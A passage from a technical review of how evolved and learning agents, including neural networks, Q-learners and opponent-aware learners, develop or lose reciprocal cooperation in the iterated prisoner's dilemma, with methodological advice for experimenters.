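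Shared ancestry can also link appearance and behaviour. *The evolution of cooperation under imperfect phenotypic recognition* (2026) describes models in which cooperators help only those who share an inherited marker. Offspring inherit both marker and strategy, so players with the same marker tend to have the same strategy until mutation separates the two. One such model suggests that cooperation evolves more easily when appearance has more dimensions. Relatedness can thus help cooperation evolve even in a model that doesn't assume it. One could test whether this happens in Morozov and Feigel's populations by shuffling the players' appearances in every generation. If cooperation then collapsed, it would have depended on an inherited link between appearance and behaviour.

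The idea also has precedents. Feigel's *Evolution of cooperation and communication skills as a consequence of environment fluctuations* used two numbers to describe how well a player recognises an opponent's intentions and responds to them. If the numbers are equal, the player ignores the opponent. *Evolving cooperation* used a genetic algorithm to study individual recognition in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, varying how many interactions players remembered and how long pairs stayed together.

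### Is an opponent-specific response reciprocity?

A network that responds to its opponent's pattern of behaviour may be reciprocating, depending on which behaviour it responds to, but one that responds only to appearance is not, however selective it is. Morozov and Feigel's mechanism allows for both kinds of response, so it would be misleading to call the whole mechanism either reciprocal or non-reciprocal.

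The two are easy to confuse in records of play. Suppose that in half of all pairs both players like each other's looks and cooperate 90% of the time, while in the other half both cooperate 10% of the time. No player responds to the other's moves. An experimenter who pools all the pairs will find that players cooperate 82% of the time after a partner's C and 18% after a partner's D. This looks like an r of 0.64, although r is 0 in every pair.

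To separate the effects of an opponent's behaviour and identity, an experimenter can change the opponent's past moves while keeping its appearance the same, and then do the reverse. Any change in the network's cooperation is a response to behaviour in the first test and to identity in the second. A network may respond to both, for example by forgiving defections only from opponents of a certain kind.

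Strategies can also recognise one another by their moves. Knight, Harper and colleagues (2018), in *Evolution reinforces cooperation with the emergence of self-recognition mechanisms*, trained strategies to take over populations or to resist invaders. Those that resisted best used handshakes, opening sequences of moves by which a strategy recognises its own kind. A handshake player responds to its partner's past moves, but it needn't return help for help. It may require a defection at the right moment and treat a constant cooperator as an outsider.

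### What to record and how many times to run it

The average level of cooperation isn't enough to explain a coevolutionary run, because an always-cooperate population that is about to collapse has the same average as a tit-for-tat population. An experimenter should save the networks' complete weights and record each network's parent at regular intervals. Each network should also play a fixed set of test opponents, including some that defect, so that a loss of reciprocity can be detected before defectors appear in the population. The experimenter should report the payoffs, the rule for ending games, the population size, the strength of selection, the fitness penalty for nodes and how mutation works. The replacement rate and the length of memory should be reported too, because both mattered in the experiments by Iliopoulos and colleagues.

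García and van Veelen provide a useful method for detecting transitions. They describe a population by the fewest strategies that together make up at least 90% of it, so short-lived mutants don't count as changes. They then check whether each new strategy was advantageous, disadvantageous or neutral when it entered. To apply this method to evolved networks, the experimenter first has to group them by how they play, because their weights are almost never identical. With noisy networks, "neutral" has to mean that the difference in payoff is too small for selection to act on in a population of that size.

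They also test whether a common strategy is an equilibrium, meaning that no other strategy does better against it. For a finite-state machine, a program calculates the best total payoff an opponent can get from each state. It sets every state's value to zero, then repeatedly replaces each value with the higher of the payoffs from cooperating and defecting, counting the immediate payoff plus δ times the value of the next state. The error shrinks by at least a factor of δ with each pass. If the best total is no higher than what the machine earns against its own copy, the machine is an equilibrium. For tit-for-tat with the payoffs in the table, both totals are 12, so it is an equilibrium. They must translate a recurrent network into a state machine before applying this test.

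Each run counts as one repeat. Ten runs, as in McNally's study, are enough to show that cycles happen but too few to establish how common an outcome is. If seven of ten populations end up cooperative, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion is about 35% to 93%. If 70 of 100 do, it is 60% to 79%. An experimenter comparing two settings with true proportions of 50% and 70% needs about 93 runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

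More runs don't make up for runs that are too short. If populations cycle, the state at the final generation depends on when the experimenter stopped, so it is better to report the fraction of time each population spent cooperating and how often cooperation collapsed and recovered. A simple way to check whether the runs are long enough is to start half of them with defectors and half with reciprocators. If average cooperation still differs between the two halves late in the runs, the starting population is still influencing the result, and the runs need to continue.

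## Training a network against a fixed set of opponents

If a network's opponents are fixed programs instead of other evolving networks, the same weights keep earning roughly the same score, so the cycles described in the previous section can't arise. Because each opponent keeps its own rule in every generation, the network does best by working out which kind of opponent it faces and playing the best reply to that kind. Morozov and Feigel's players could recognise opponents by appearance, but tournament players usually see no labels, so the network has to tell its opponents apart by their moves alone.

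### When a test defection pays

A player has to defect to tell always-cooperate, tit-for-tat and grim apart, because all three cooperate with a player that always cooperates. The difference matters because a player can earn 5 a round by defecting against always-cooperate, while the other two punish defection.

Suppose a tester defects in round 1 and cooperates in round 2. If the opponent cooperates in round 2, it must be always-cooperate, and the tester defects from round 3 onwards. If the opponent retaliates, the tester cooperates again in round 3. Tit-for-tat cooperates in that round and grim doesn't, so the tester then cooperates with tit-for-tat and defects against grim. These are its total payoffs over 200 rounds of the 5, 3, 1, 0 game:

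| Opponent | Tester | Player that never defects first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always-cooperate | 998 | 600 | +398 |
| Tit-for-tat | 599 | 600 | −1 |
| Grim | 202 | 600 | −398 |

Testing scores higher than cooperating throughout, which averages 3.00 points a round, if 398 times the share of always-cooperate players is greater than 398 times the share of grim players plus the share of tit-for-tat players. If grim makes up 20% of the pool and the rest are always-cooperate and tit-for-tat, the tester matches that score when always-cooperate makes up just over 20%. It averages 2.80 when always-cooperate makes up 10%, and 3.20 at 30%. The length of the game hardly affects the threshold, because over n rounds the tester's gain against always-cooperate and its loss against grim are both 2(n − 1) points.

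A network that learned in the 30% pool to test opponents by defecting would therefore do worse than plain tit-for-tat in the 10% pool, with the same weights. Axelrod's best evolved strings opened with a test defection.

### Seventeen inputs and five hidden nodes

*Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Harper, Knight and colleagues, 2017) trained players against a much larger pool of over 170 strategies from the Axelrod library, an open-source collection that includes many published strategies. Some of the players were feedforward networks with one hidden layer, and five hidden nodes were enough for a network to do well.

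Each network received 17 hand-designed inputs. Twelve described six moves: the opponent's first two, the opponent's last two and the network's own last two. Each move had one input for C and another for D, so the pair could also represent a move that hadn't happened yet. Four inputs gave the number of times each player had cooperated and defected so far, and the last gave the round number.

These counts give a feedforward network a memory of the whole match, like the running count of defections that lets a single unit play grim. Five nodes were enough to use this summary of the history, but they didn't have to produce it. Harper and colleagues acknowledge that people chose the features.

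Harper and colleagues call their training reinforcement learning, but they trained the networks with the evolutionary loop described in the first section. By default, the loop ran for 500 generations, scored players by their average payoff and kept the best 10 of 40 in each generation. They used the same method to train lookup tables, state machines and hidden Markov models, which are state machines that choose their moves and changes of state probabilistically. The best lookup table had 64 entries and based each move on the opponent's first two moves and each player's last two.

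They then ran a tournament of 176 strategies, with 200 rounds per match, and repeated it 50,000 times. They did the same with a 5% chance of flipping each move. The table gives average payoffs per round.

| Player | No noise | 5% noise |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table, 64 entries | 2.955 | outside the top 15 |
| Hidden Markov model, 5 states | 2.954 | 2.392 |
| State machine, 16 states | 2.952 | 2.375 |
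| Network, 5 hidden nodes | 2.912 | 2.410 |
| State machine, 4 states | 2.910 | 2.393 |
| State machine, 16 states, trained with noise | 2.919 | 2.515 |
| Network, 5 hidden nodes, trained with noise | 2.864 | 2.534 |
| DBS, written by hand | 2.857 | 2.573 |

Without noise, trained players took the first 11 places, and the network scored about 0.04 less per round than the best of them. The 50,000 repetitions of the tournament make the ranking of these particular players reliable, but each kind of player had only a few trained examples, so new training runs could change the order. A trained memory-one strategy, which consists of only four probabilities, averaged 2.901, which is 0.011 less than the network with its 17 inputs.

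Noise changed the rankings considerably. DBS, a program that models its opponent and allows for errors, won, and the network trained with noise came second. The best lookup table dropped out of the top 15. Harper and colleagues suggest that two rounds of history are too few to separate accidents from test defections, apologies and retaliation. The table may also have done worse because it uses the opponent's first two moves, which are more sensitive to a single error than running counts are. In about 10% of matches, noise flips at least one of those moves, and the table then looks up entries for the wrong kind of opponent until the match ends.

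Training with noise lowered the network's payoff by 0.048 in the noiseless tournament and raised it by 0.124 in the noisy one. It also reduced the number of noisy matches in which the network outscored its opponent, from about 138 of 175 to 75. The network trained without noise probably retaliates for too long after an accidental defection, which lowers both players' payoffs but lowers the opponent's more.

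### How the trained players treat simple opponents

The top scorers in the noiseless tournament never defected first. Against tit-for-tat and always-cooperate, such a player cooperates in all 200 rounds and gets 3 a round, although it could get 5 a round by defecting against always-cooperate. Harper and colleagues point out that several opponents in the training pool retaliated harshly. With such opponents in the pool, the tester described above loses more than it gains.

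Against always-defect, the top scorers cooperated in the first round and quickly learned to retaliate. A player that defects from the second round onward averages 0.995 per round, almost the maximum of 1 possible against this opponent.

The trained players exploit some opponents, but only ones that defect first. The five-node network outscored about 43 of its 175 opponents. A player that never defects first can outscore an opponent only if that opponent defects first and later cooperates while the player is defecting. Tit-for-tat can't outscore anyone, because it returns to cooperation as soon as the opponent does.

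The trained memory-one strategy shows how this exploitation can work. It cooperates with probability 1 after CC, 0.52 after CD, 0 after DC and 0.12 after DD. If an always-cooperate player defects once by accident, the strategy defects in reply with probability 0.48. That reply produces DC, after which it always defects, so it keeps defecting for the rest of the match. Against always-defect, it still cooperates in about 20% of rounds.

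Its degree of reciprocity is 0.48 after its own cooperation but −0.12 after its own defection, so it returns cooperation while both players are cooperating but exploits a partner that tries to restore cooperation. When Harper and colleagues restricted a trained lookup table to one round of history and fixed moves, they got grim, which also exploits such a partner. Training for payoff in this pool therefore produced conditional cooperation, but not necessarily the forgiveness of tit-for-tat.

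### Invaders, resistors and recognition of copies

A strategy that scores well in a tournament won't necessarily spread through a population, because as it spreads it meets more and more copies of itself. In 2018 Knight and colleagues tested this with 164 strategies from the same library, including Harper's trained players. They ran a Moran process for every pair of strategies, in populations of 2 to 14.

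As in García and Traulsen's model, players reproduce one at a time, here with a probability proportional to their total payoff from 200-round matches against everyone else. There is no mutation, so the process ends when one strategy has taken over the population, which biologists call fixation. Suppose the newcomers' average payoff is f_k and the residents' is g_k when there are k newcomers. If each pairing has a fixed average payoff, a single newcomer in a population of N takes over with probability

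1 / (1 + Σ_{j=1}^{N−1} Π_{k=1}^{j} g_k/f_k).

If two strategies always earn the same, a strategy that starts with one player in a population of N has a 1/N chance of taking over. For one tit-for-tat player among 13 always-defect players, the chance is about 21%, three times the 7% expected by chance alone. The first tit-for-tat player earns slightly less than the always-defect players, but once there are two, they earn 3 points a round from each other.

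The best invaders in populations of 14 were players trained for payoff. A single copy of the 16-state machine took over in 21% of runs on average, and two evolved networks did so in 20%. Their median result was about 8%, close to chance. Many opponents never defect first, and two such strategies cooperate throughout when they meet, so neither gains on the other.

Knight and colleagues also trained three state machines for success in the Moran process itself, starting from populations in which half the players were copies of the machine. Two of these, TF1 and TF2, were the best at resisting invasion apart from Collective Strategy, which was written by hand. Starting with 13 copies against one intruder, TF1 took over the whole population 99.7% of the time, compared with about 93% for a strategy with no advantage.

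TF1 and TF2 both evolved a handshake. TF1 opens with C, C, D, then cooperates only if the opponent has made the same moves. TF2 plays C, D, D against a copy of itself before cooperating. Machines of the same size trained for payoff had no handshake, which is good evidence that the training objective produced it. The study doesn't show that networks would evolve one, because all three players trained for the Moran process were state machines.

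A handshake, a move that lets copies of a strategy recognize each other, can make the strategy good at resisting invasion but poor at invading. Two copies of TF1 both defect in round 3, which loses them 2 points each, and then cooperate, for an average of 2.99 points a round. Tit-for-tat fails the handshake because it cooperates in round 3. If TF1 keeps defecting after that, it averages 1.04 and tit-for-tat averages 1.02. One tit-for-tat player among 13 copies of TF1 therefore earns 1.02 a round, while the copies average 2.84. One TF1 player among 13 tit-for-tat players likewise earns about a third as much as the others.

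TF1 looks almost perfectly cooperative when it plays a copy of itself, but the only other strategy that got it to cooperate for long was Prober 4, and this took about 20 rounds. TF1 reciprocates only with partners that have passed its test. With a copy of itself, for example, it answers a later defection with defection.

To detect this, an experimenter can record the opening moves of two copies of the network playing each other, have a probe replay them, and then vary the probe's later moves. The experimenter should also test the same variations after an opening of constant cooperation. A network that returns cooperation after both openings reciprocates with strangers, while one that returns it only after the recorded opening is selective.

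The population size also affects which strategy looks best. Always-defect was the second-best invader in populations of two, where a player succeeds by scoring more than its only opponent. It ranked 101st in populations of 14, where players using the same strategy also have to score well against each other.

### Recurrent networks trained on best replies

An experimenter can work out good moves in advance and train a network to predict them, instead of giving the network one score for all its games. In *Understanding responses to environments for the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Glynatsi (2020) used an evolutionary algorithm to find a best-response sequence of moves for each of 192 opponents. She then trained long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) to predict the moves in these sequences. An LSTM is a recurrent network with learned gates that control how much of a stored value it keeps, replaces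 or passes on, so it can hold information over many rounds more easily than a plain recurrent network.

Training the networks produced 24 new strategies, and Glynatsi reports that they won standard tournaments. This shows that recurrent networks can learn strong strategies from examples of good play, but it doesn't establish that they learn reciprocity, because the best response to a pool of opponents can include exploiting the weaker ones.

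The evolutionary algorithm searches for a best response to one opponent, but a network starts each match with no information about which opponent it faces. The best sequence against always-cooperate begins with D, and the best one against grim begins with C. The network has no basis for choosing between D and C before the opponent has moved, so it can only learn a compromise.

A network can also learn from a fixed sequence when the game ends. Against tit-for-tat in a 200-round match, the best sequence is 199 cooperations followed by a defection, which earns 602 points, compared with 600 for cooperating throughout. A network that learns such endings may defect late in a match for reasons unrelated to its partner's behaviour. Testing it in matches of random length would show whether it relies on the round number.

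### Later training studies

Two more recent studies of trained strategies are relevant to the choice of opponents, although neither reports neural network results. In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning framework for exploring dominant strategies*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained 49 Q-learners whose lookup tables covered the previous two rounds. The learners played 20-round games against each other and against 49 fixed "mentors", which were seven copies each of tit-for-tat, generous tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, grim and three more elaborate reciprocators.

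Su and colleagues call the strategy they found memory-two bilateral reciprocity. By their summary, it copies the opponent's last move with two exceptions. It cooperates in round 2 if it cooperated in round 1 and the opponent defected, and it cooperates after two rounds of mutual defection. It came second to one of the mentors, GradualTFT, in a tournament with all seven types, but it took over in most of their simulated populations.

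Much of this success depends on every player's first move being random. When two copies of the new strategy meet, both cooperate on the first move in a quarter of games, one defects in half, and both defect in a quarter. Over 20 rounds, they average 3.000, 2.975 and 2.800 in these three cases, or 2.938 overall, which is also the average payoff that Su and colleagues report for populations with the new strategy. Two tit-for-tat players with random first moves average only 2.25. If they start by cooperating, as tit-for-tat normally does, they average 3.000, and the new strategy cannot improve on that.

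After a single mistake in mid-game, neither exception applies, so two copies fall into the same alternating retaliation as two tit-for-tat players. Su and colleagues found that the strategy became less effective as errors increased, but it still did best at an error rate of 1% and tied for first with generous tit-for-tat at 5%.

The training also favoured cooperation in other ways. Su and colleagues set the payoff for mutual defection at 0.1 during training to make defection less attractive, and none of the mentors was an unconditional cooperator that the learners could exploit. In later tests, they changed the payoffs and added eight strategies designed to control the opponent's payoff, three recent strategies with longer memories and more than 10,000 random memory-one strategies. These tests are a serious check against opponents from outside the training pool, but they omit Harper's trained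 lookup tables and state machines, which are natural rivals.

*Evolution of strategies in iterated games* (Li, Deb Nath and Al-amin, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Its experiments use ten hand-written strategies and Q-learning with lookup tables. The subtitle mentions deep reinforcement learning and a hybrid of genetic search and CMA-ES, a method that samples candidate solutions from a normal distribution and reshapes the distribution around the best ones. The paper leaves these methods to future work, so it can't show how well any of them trains a player.

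Li and colleagues found that three strategies with two rounds of memory made up 61% of their evolved populations, and they conclude that such strategies dominate. But two of the three, tit-for-two-tats and a more tolerant version of grim, account for 54 of the 61 percentage points. The study's conclusion also rests on only three of the 65,536 possible deterministic strategies with two rounds of memory.

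Li and colleagues found that ten copies of each of the three strategies always took over from 90 always-defect players, but they didn't report the same test for tit-for-tat as a baseline. In 20-round games without errors, ten tit-for-tat players would average 1.14 points a round and the defectors 1.02. Ten tit-for-two-tats players would average 1.09 and the defectors 1.04. Tit-for-tat has the larger advantage even though it remembers only one round, so a successful invasion doesn't show that remembering a second round helped.

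The paper also reports a value of 0.25 for how much tit-for-two-tats depends on its own last move. By the paper's own definition, the value should be 0, because the strategy depends only on the opponent's moves.

### Checking for over-fitting to the pool

A player over-fits if it learns peculiarities of its training opponents that don't help it against others. To check for this, an experimenter can set some opponents aside before training and test the finished network on them. Harper and colleagues did this only in part. They trained most of their players on an older version of the library that lacked DBS and several other strategies, but the players had met many of their tournament opponents in training.

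Setting aside whole families of strategies for testing is better than picking strategies at random. Harper's field included five versions of generous tit-for-tat and ten versions of a rule that follows the majority of the opponent's past moves. If an experimenter sets aside a random 20% of the players, the majority rules have about a 90% chance of being split between the test set and the training pool. The network could then do well on the test because it has trained against near-copies of the test opponents. These families also skew the training score, because an average over all players counts the majority rule ten times.

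In the revival of Axelrod's second tournament, evolved players still finished near the top of a field that included old Fortran programs they had probably not played before. This offers some reassurance, but the field was only partly new because it also contained much of the modern library.

Adding noise shows how the network behaves after histories that rarely or never occur in games without it. The experimenter should use several error rates, including some that the network didn't train with. DBS, for example, won with 5% noise but not with 1%. Separate scores for each opponent show whether the network loses payoff through endless retaliation or by forgiving players that exploit it.

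Changing the mix of opponents often requires no new games. A tournament score is an average of the scores against each opponent, so an experimenter who keeps those scores can recalculate the average for any mix. In the tester example, recalculating would show that the tester's advantage disappears when always-cooperate falls to 20% of the pool. New games are needed if the match length or noise also changes. Glynatsi compared 195 strategies in 45,600 tournaments that varied in these respects and found that no strategy was best in all of them.

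The experimenter should also compare a network's scores with those of tit-for-tat, grim and a trained memory-one strategy, to see how much of the score a much simpler player could get. For a small known pool of opponents, the experimenter can calculate the exact best policy (see the section on reading and repairing strategies), and its score is the upper limit. The experimenter should also repeat the training from different random initial weights and report every result. If only one network in ten beats the trained memory-one strategy on opponents it has never played, the best network's score is a poor guide to what the training usually produces.

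## Training by reward while the partner is also learning

When a network's partner is also learning, the partner's responses change from one update to the next, so a move that earned a high reward early on may earn a low one later. Two networks learning together can settle into mutual defection even if each would have learned to cooperate with a fixed tit-for-tat partner. What each network learns depends on how strongly the other responds to its moves at the time.

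### When a partner makes cooperation pay

In this section, b and c are the benefit and cost of cooperating in the donation game, and the bias of a network appears in words. Suppose the partner plays a reactive strategy (p′, q′) with degree of reciprocity r′. In a long game, a player who cooperates in a fraction x of the rounds receives cooperation in a fraction x′ = q′ + r′x. The player's average payoff is therefore

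bx′ − cx = bq′ + (br′ − c)x.

The player controls only x, so cooperating more often raises its payoff if r′ is greater than c/b and lowers it if r′ is less. With b = 2 and c = 1, the threshold is 1/2. The table shows the formula's results for two sigmoid units, with p and q calculated from the earlier formulas.

| Partner | p′ | q′ | r′ | Payoff for never cooperating | Payoff for always cooperating |
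|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight 3, bias 2 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.99 |
| Weight 0.5, bias 0 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.76 | 0.24 |

The same learner learns to cooperate with the first unit and to defect against the second. Both units reciprocate, but the second does so too weakly to make up for what the learner gives up by cooperating.

The formula also implies that two strategies that cooperate equally often earn the same payoff against a reactive partner, whether or not they respond to its moves. Payoff therefore doesn't reward reciprocity itself, and a learner that meets a strongly reciprocal partner may become an unconditional cooperator. If it becomes a reciprocator instead, that is a side effect of how learning changed x.

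### Two learners that start unresponsive

A learner that follows its payoff gradient changes each of its numbers in proportion to the effect of that number on its payoff. Wolfe and Plotkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games*, derive these effects for a player with reactive strategy (p, q) and degree of reciprocity r. In the notation used here, they are

effect of raising p = (br′ − c) · x′ / (1 − rr′)
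effect of raising q = (br′ − c) · (1 − x′) / (1 − rr′).

Let p be a player's probability of cooperating after its partner cooperates, and q its probability of cooperating after its partner defects. The player's reciprocity is p − q. The reward gradients for p and q both have the sign of br′ − c, where b is the benefit of receiving cooperation, c is the cost of cooperating, and r′ is the partner's reciprocity. So p and q rise together or fall together, but they move at different speeds because p matters only after the partner cooperates and q only after it defects. If the partner defects 90% of the time, q changes nine times as fast as p. A player that is learning to defect can therefore become more reciprocal for a while, because its q falls faster than its p.

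This effect is too weak to rescue two learners that start out ignoring each other. Take two identical sigmoid units, each with a weight and bias of 0, that repeatedly take small steps up their own payoff gradients at the same time. Dividing one gradient by the other and integrating gives a relation between p and q that holds throughout their learning:

ln(p/(1 − p)) − 1/p = ln(q/(1 − q)) + 1/(1 − q) − 4.

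| p | q | r | Rounds in which each cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 22% |
| 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 12% |
| 0.21 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 5% |
| 0.17 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 1% |

The degree of reciprocity, r, peaks at about 0.17. If the benefit of cooperating, b, is less than about six times its cost, c, then r never reaches c/b and both units learn to defect.

If both units instead start with a weight of 3 and a bias of 2, r begins at 0.72. With b = 2 and c = 1, both learn to cooperate more, which raises q towards 0.5 and lowers r towards 0.5. Learning stops at r = 0.5 because the gradient is zero there. The pair then cooperates in over 99% of rounds, and each unit reciprocates just enough to make the other's cooperation worthwhile.

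Networks usually start with small random weights, which puts them much closer to the first case. A unit with no bias has an r above 1/2 only if its weight is above 1.1. If initial weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, a weight of 1.1 is 11 standard deviations from zero. An experimenter can check for this problem by measuring r in both networks during training and comparing it with c/b.

### A population with fast and slow learners

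Wolfe and Plotkin studied learners that each play against a whole population. They simulated 2,500 players with b = 1 and c = 1/2, each starting with random values of p and q, so about one in eight started with r above 1/2. At every step, each player moved up the gradient of its own average payoff against the population. They kept every probability between 0.001 and 0.999.

When all the players had the same learning rate, 0.2, the population ended at always-defect. When the rates varied between 0.01 and 0.39, it ended at a generous tit-for-tat with p close to 1 and q close to 1/2.

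The difference comes from the two speeds of learning. In the starting population, every strategy's gradient favours lowering both p and q, so fast learners soon end up with low values of both. Slow learners have barely changed by the time most of the others defect. From then on, their q falls up to 999 times as fast as their p, because their partners almost never cooperate, and some of them reach the lowest possible q while their p is still high. Once everyone's q is at its minimum, these players can make cooperation worthwhile for the rest.

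To test whether the early phase determined the outcome, Wolfe and Plotkin switched the learning rates at this point. A population that had trained with varied rates still became cooperative after switching to a uniform, sufficiently low rate, and one that had trained with a uniform rate still ended in defection after switching to varied rates.

Their main theorem covers populations in which every player's q is at the minimum. It uses the population average of (bs − c)(s + 1), where s is a player's degree of reciprocity. If this average is positive and q stays at the minimum, every player reaches tit-for-tat in a finite number of steps. The condition for always-defect is stricter because each positive contribution is multiplied by 1/(1 − Ls)², where L = 1 − 2ε, before averaging. If the average is still negative, every player reaches always-defect in a finite number of steps. Both results hold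 for any mixture of learning rates.

The two conditions are far apart in a population of only tit-for-tat and always-defect players. With the simulation's settings, the theorem guarantees tit-for-tat if more than about a third of players are tit-for-tat. It guarantees always-defect only if fewer than about eight in a million are, so even one tit-for-tat player among 2,500 rules out that guarantee. The gap is large because two highly reciprocal players echo each other's moves, so a small change in p has a very large effect on payoff. Between the two limits, players near tit-for-tat gain by cooperating more while players near always-defect lose by it, and the theorem doesn't determine the outcome.

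The tit-for-tat half of the theorem also assumes that players stay on the line it describes, but they leave that line as the population approaches tit-for-tat. Once every player's r is above c/b, raising q also increases a player's payoff, so the players become more forgiving. In the simulations, the population with varied rates left the line before meeting the condition for tit-for-tat, while the population with a uniform rate met the condition for always-defect by step 1,900. The theorem therefore explains the collapse, but the evidence for lasting cooperation comes mainly from simulation.

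That evidence is fairly strong within the model. Wolfe and Plotkin ran 500 simulations for each kind of population, in which they moved some of the players away from generous tit-for-tat. The populations with varied rates always returned to the highest p, while those with a uniform rate never did. Cooperation also appeared with 10, 100 and 1,000 players, although the outcome was less predictable in the smallest populations.

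The model is also idealised in that its players know their exact gradient against the entire population, use only reactive strategies, and have fixed learning rates. Adding small random noise to the updates also led a population with a uniform learning rate close to generous tit-for-tat, but two noisy learners on their own still ended in mutual defection. The two-player result matters for experiments with neural networks, which often train only two players.

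Every update in this model depends only on payoff, with no separate reward for reciprocating. But the random starting strategies already include strong reciprocators, and Wolfe and Plotkin acknowledge that varied learning rates can only preserve them. A population of networks with small initial weights would start with almost none.

### Q-learners with a memory of past rounds

In a gradient model, each player knows the partner's current strategy. A Q-learner has to estimate the value of its moves from past payoffs, some of which came from a strategy the partner has since abandoned. Sandholm and Crites encountered this problem when they paired their learners in 1996. They point out that the second learner also had no built-in policy for encouraging cooperation. Neither learner gave the other a reliable reason to cooperate at the start, and each changed too quickly for the other to learn its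 responses.

Lookup tables may have done better than recurrent networks in those games because an update to a table changes a single entry, while an update to a network's weights also changes its estimates for other histories. In the experiment, learners trained on payoff alone learned to respond well to a reciprocator more reliably than they learned to reciprocate.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed two Q-learners that play the donation game and choose each move based on the outcome of the last round. They found two cooperative equilibria, grim and win-stay-lose-shift.

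Both conditions follow from comparing continued cooperation with a single defection. Let γ be the weight a learner gives the next round's payoff relative to the present one. Two grim players who keep cooperating each expect (b − c)/(1 − γ). A player who defects gets b once and then nothing, so cooperation is better when γ > c/b. Two win-stay, lose-shift players return to cooperation two rounds after a defection. Over those two rounds, the defector gets b and then 0, while continued cooperation is worth (b − c)(1 + γ), so cooperation is better when γ > c/(b − c).

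With b = 3 and c = 1, grim needs a γ above 1/3 and win-stay, lose-shift needs a γ above 1/2. If b falls to 2, the threshold for win-stay, lose-shift rises to 1, which no learner with a γ below 1 can meet. When both strategies are possible, win-stay, lose-shift is more robust. Geng and colleagues found that grim becomes unstable when γ is large and random exploration is rare, and that their simulated learners reliably reached win-stay, lose-shift. *Emergence of Cooperation in Two-agent Repeated Games with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also reports that strong memory and a high regard for future payoffs lead two Q-learners to win-stay, lose-shift and high cooperation.

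Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for these learners, because a learner whose partner plays tit-for-tat will stop playing it. Cooperating with such a partner lowers the learner's payoff by c now and raises it by b in the next round, whatever has just happened. If γ is above c/b, the learner therefore does best to cooperate after every outcome, including a defection by its partner. If γ is below c/b, it does best to defect after every outcome.

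Payoff alone can thus produce conditional cooperation if the learner receives the last round's moves. But a high rate of cooperation doesn't establish that the cooperation is conditional. Geng and colleagues also analysed Q-learners with no memory, which cannot reciprocate. These learners can still settle into cooperating more often than defecting if they start with sufficiently optimistic estimates and explore at a rate below 1 − √(c/b), which is about 29% for b = 2 and c = 1. The cooperation persists only because the learners explore too little to correct their estimates.

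In another experiment by Geng and colleagues, players learned which reactive strategy to use rather than which move to make. They started from a random mixture of strategies and shifted first to always-defect, then to tit-for-tat, and then to generous tit-for-tat. After that, they cycled among generous tit-for-tat, always-cooperate and a strategy that does the opposite of tit-for-tat, while cooperation stayed close to 100%. The players learned from payoffs which strategies to use, but the experimenters had included ready-made reciprocal strategies such as tit-for-tat among the choices.

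The number of partners can also affect how much learners cooperate. In *Evolution of cooperation with Q-learning*, Ku, Ou and colleagues (2026) placed 2,500 Q-learners on a grid and let each one see only how many of its neighbours had just cooperated. The benefit of cooperating was 11 times its cost. The share of players that preferred cooperation rose with the share of cooperating neighbours, which is a form of reciprocity towards a group, though no part of the reward encouraged it. Cooperation was highest with three neighbours. With one neighbour, the players almost always defected, and the remaining cooperation came from random exploration.

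Ku and colleagues attribute the failure with one neighbour to a lack of information, but the way they assigned neighbours may also have contributed. Each player drew its single neighbour at random from the four nearest. If the draws were independent, only about one in four players was watched by the neighbour it was watching, and r′ was effectively zero for the rest. Repeating the experiment with fixed pairs would separate the two explanations.

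### Networks that predict the partner

A player can also learn a model of its partner and plan against it. In Taiji and Ikegami (1998), *Dynamics of Internal Models in Game Players*, the model was a recurrent network that took the player's last move as input and predicted the partner's next one. After every round, the player retrained the network on the history so far, with each round counting 0.9 times as much as the one after it. The player then compared all 1,024 sequences of its own next ten moves and chose the one with the highest predicted score.

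This worked well against fixed strategies. After ten preset moves against tit-for-tat, the player cooperated for at least 100 rounds. Against tit-for-two-tats, it learned to alternate between defection and cooperation, which exploits that strategy without triggering retaliation.

Two of these players did much worse against each other, even though Taiji and Ikegami started them with models of tit-for-tat. Cooperation broke down quickly, and after a long, irregular series of moves, both players defected permanently. This took about 210 rounds with four recurrent outputs and about 90 with two. Smaller networks more readily reduced the partner's behaviour to constant defection.

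Taiji and Ikegami trace the irregular behaviour to the many different models that fit the same history about equally well. After each round, retraining could move the network from one such model to another, which changed the player's moves. Giving older rounds less weight probably made cooperation harder to sustain. After 20 rounds of mutual cooperation, the last evidence that the partner punishes defection counts for only 12% as much as the latest round.

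They also built a more sophisticated player, which assumed that its opponent was modelling it in the same way. When two of these players played each other, they also ended in permanent defection. Each predicted that the other would keep modelling it as a tit-for-tat player, and so calculated that an occasional defection would be safe.

Some later changes did produce cooperation. When the players used finite-state machines as models and stopped learning once a model was nearly perfect, several cooperative outcomes became stable, some of which depended on both players having wrong models of each other. In these experiments, reciprocity was in each player's model of its partner. The experimenters supplied that model at the start, and planning for payoff tended to destroy it.

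### Updates that allow for the partner's learning

The players so far treat the partner as fixed when they update, although their own behaviour is about to change it. Foerster, Chen and colleagues built this influence into the update itself in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2018). Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two players' strategies, and V₁ and V₂ their payoffs. An ordinary learner moves θ₁ in the direction ∇₁V₁, which raises its payoff fastest if the partner stays the same. An opponent-aware learner instead considers its payoff after the partner has taken its own learning step, η∇₂V₂. This adds a second term:

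θ₁ ← θ₁ + α [∇₁V₁ + η(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂].

Here α is the player's step size, and η is the step size it assumes for its partner. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ describes how a change in the player's strategy would shift the direction of the partner's learning, and ∇₂V₁ describes how much the player would gain from that shift.

In the donation game, the partner's learning step is proportional to br − c, where r is now the player's own degree of reciprocity. Raising r makes the partner learn to cooperate more, which benefits the player. The player's payoff therefore rewards reciprocity directly, which it never does for an ordinary learner.

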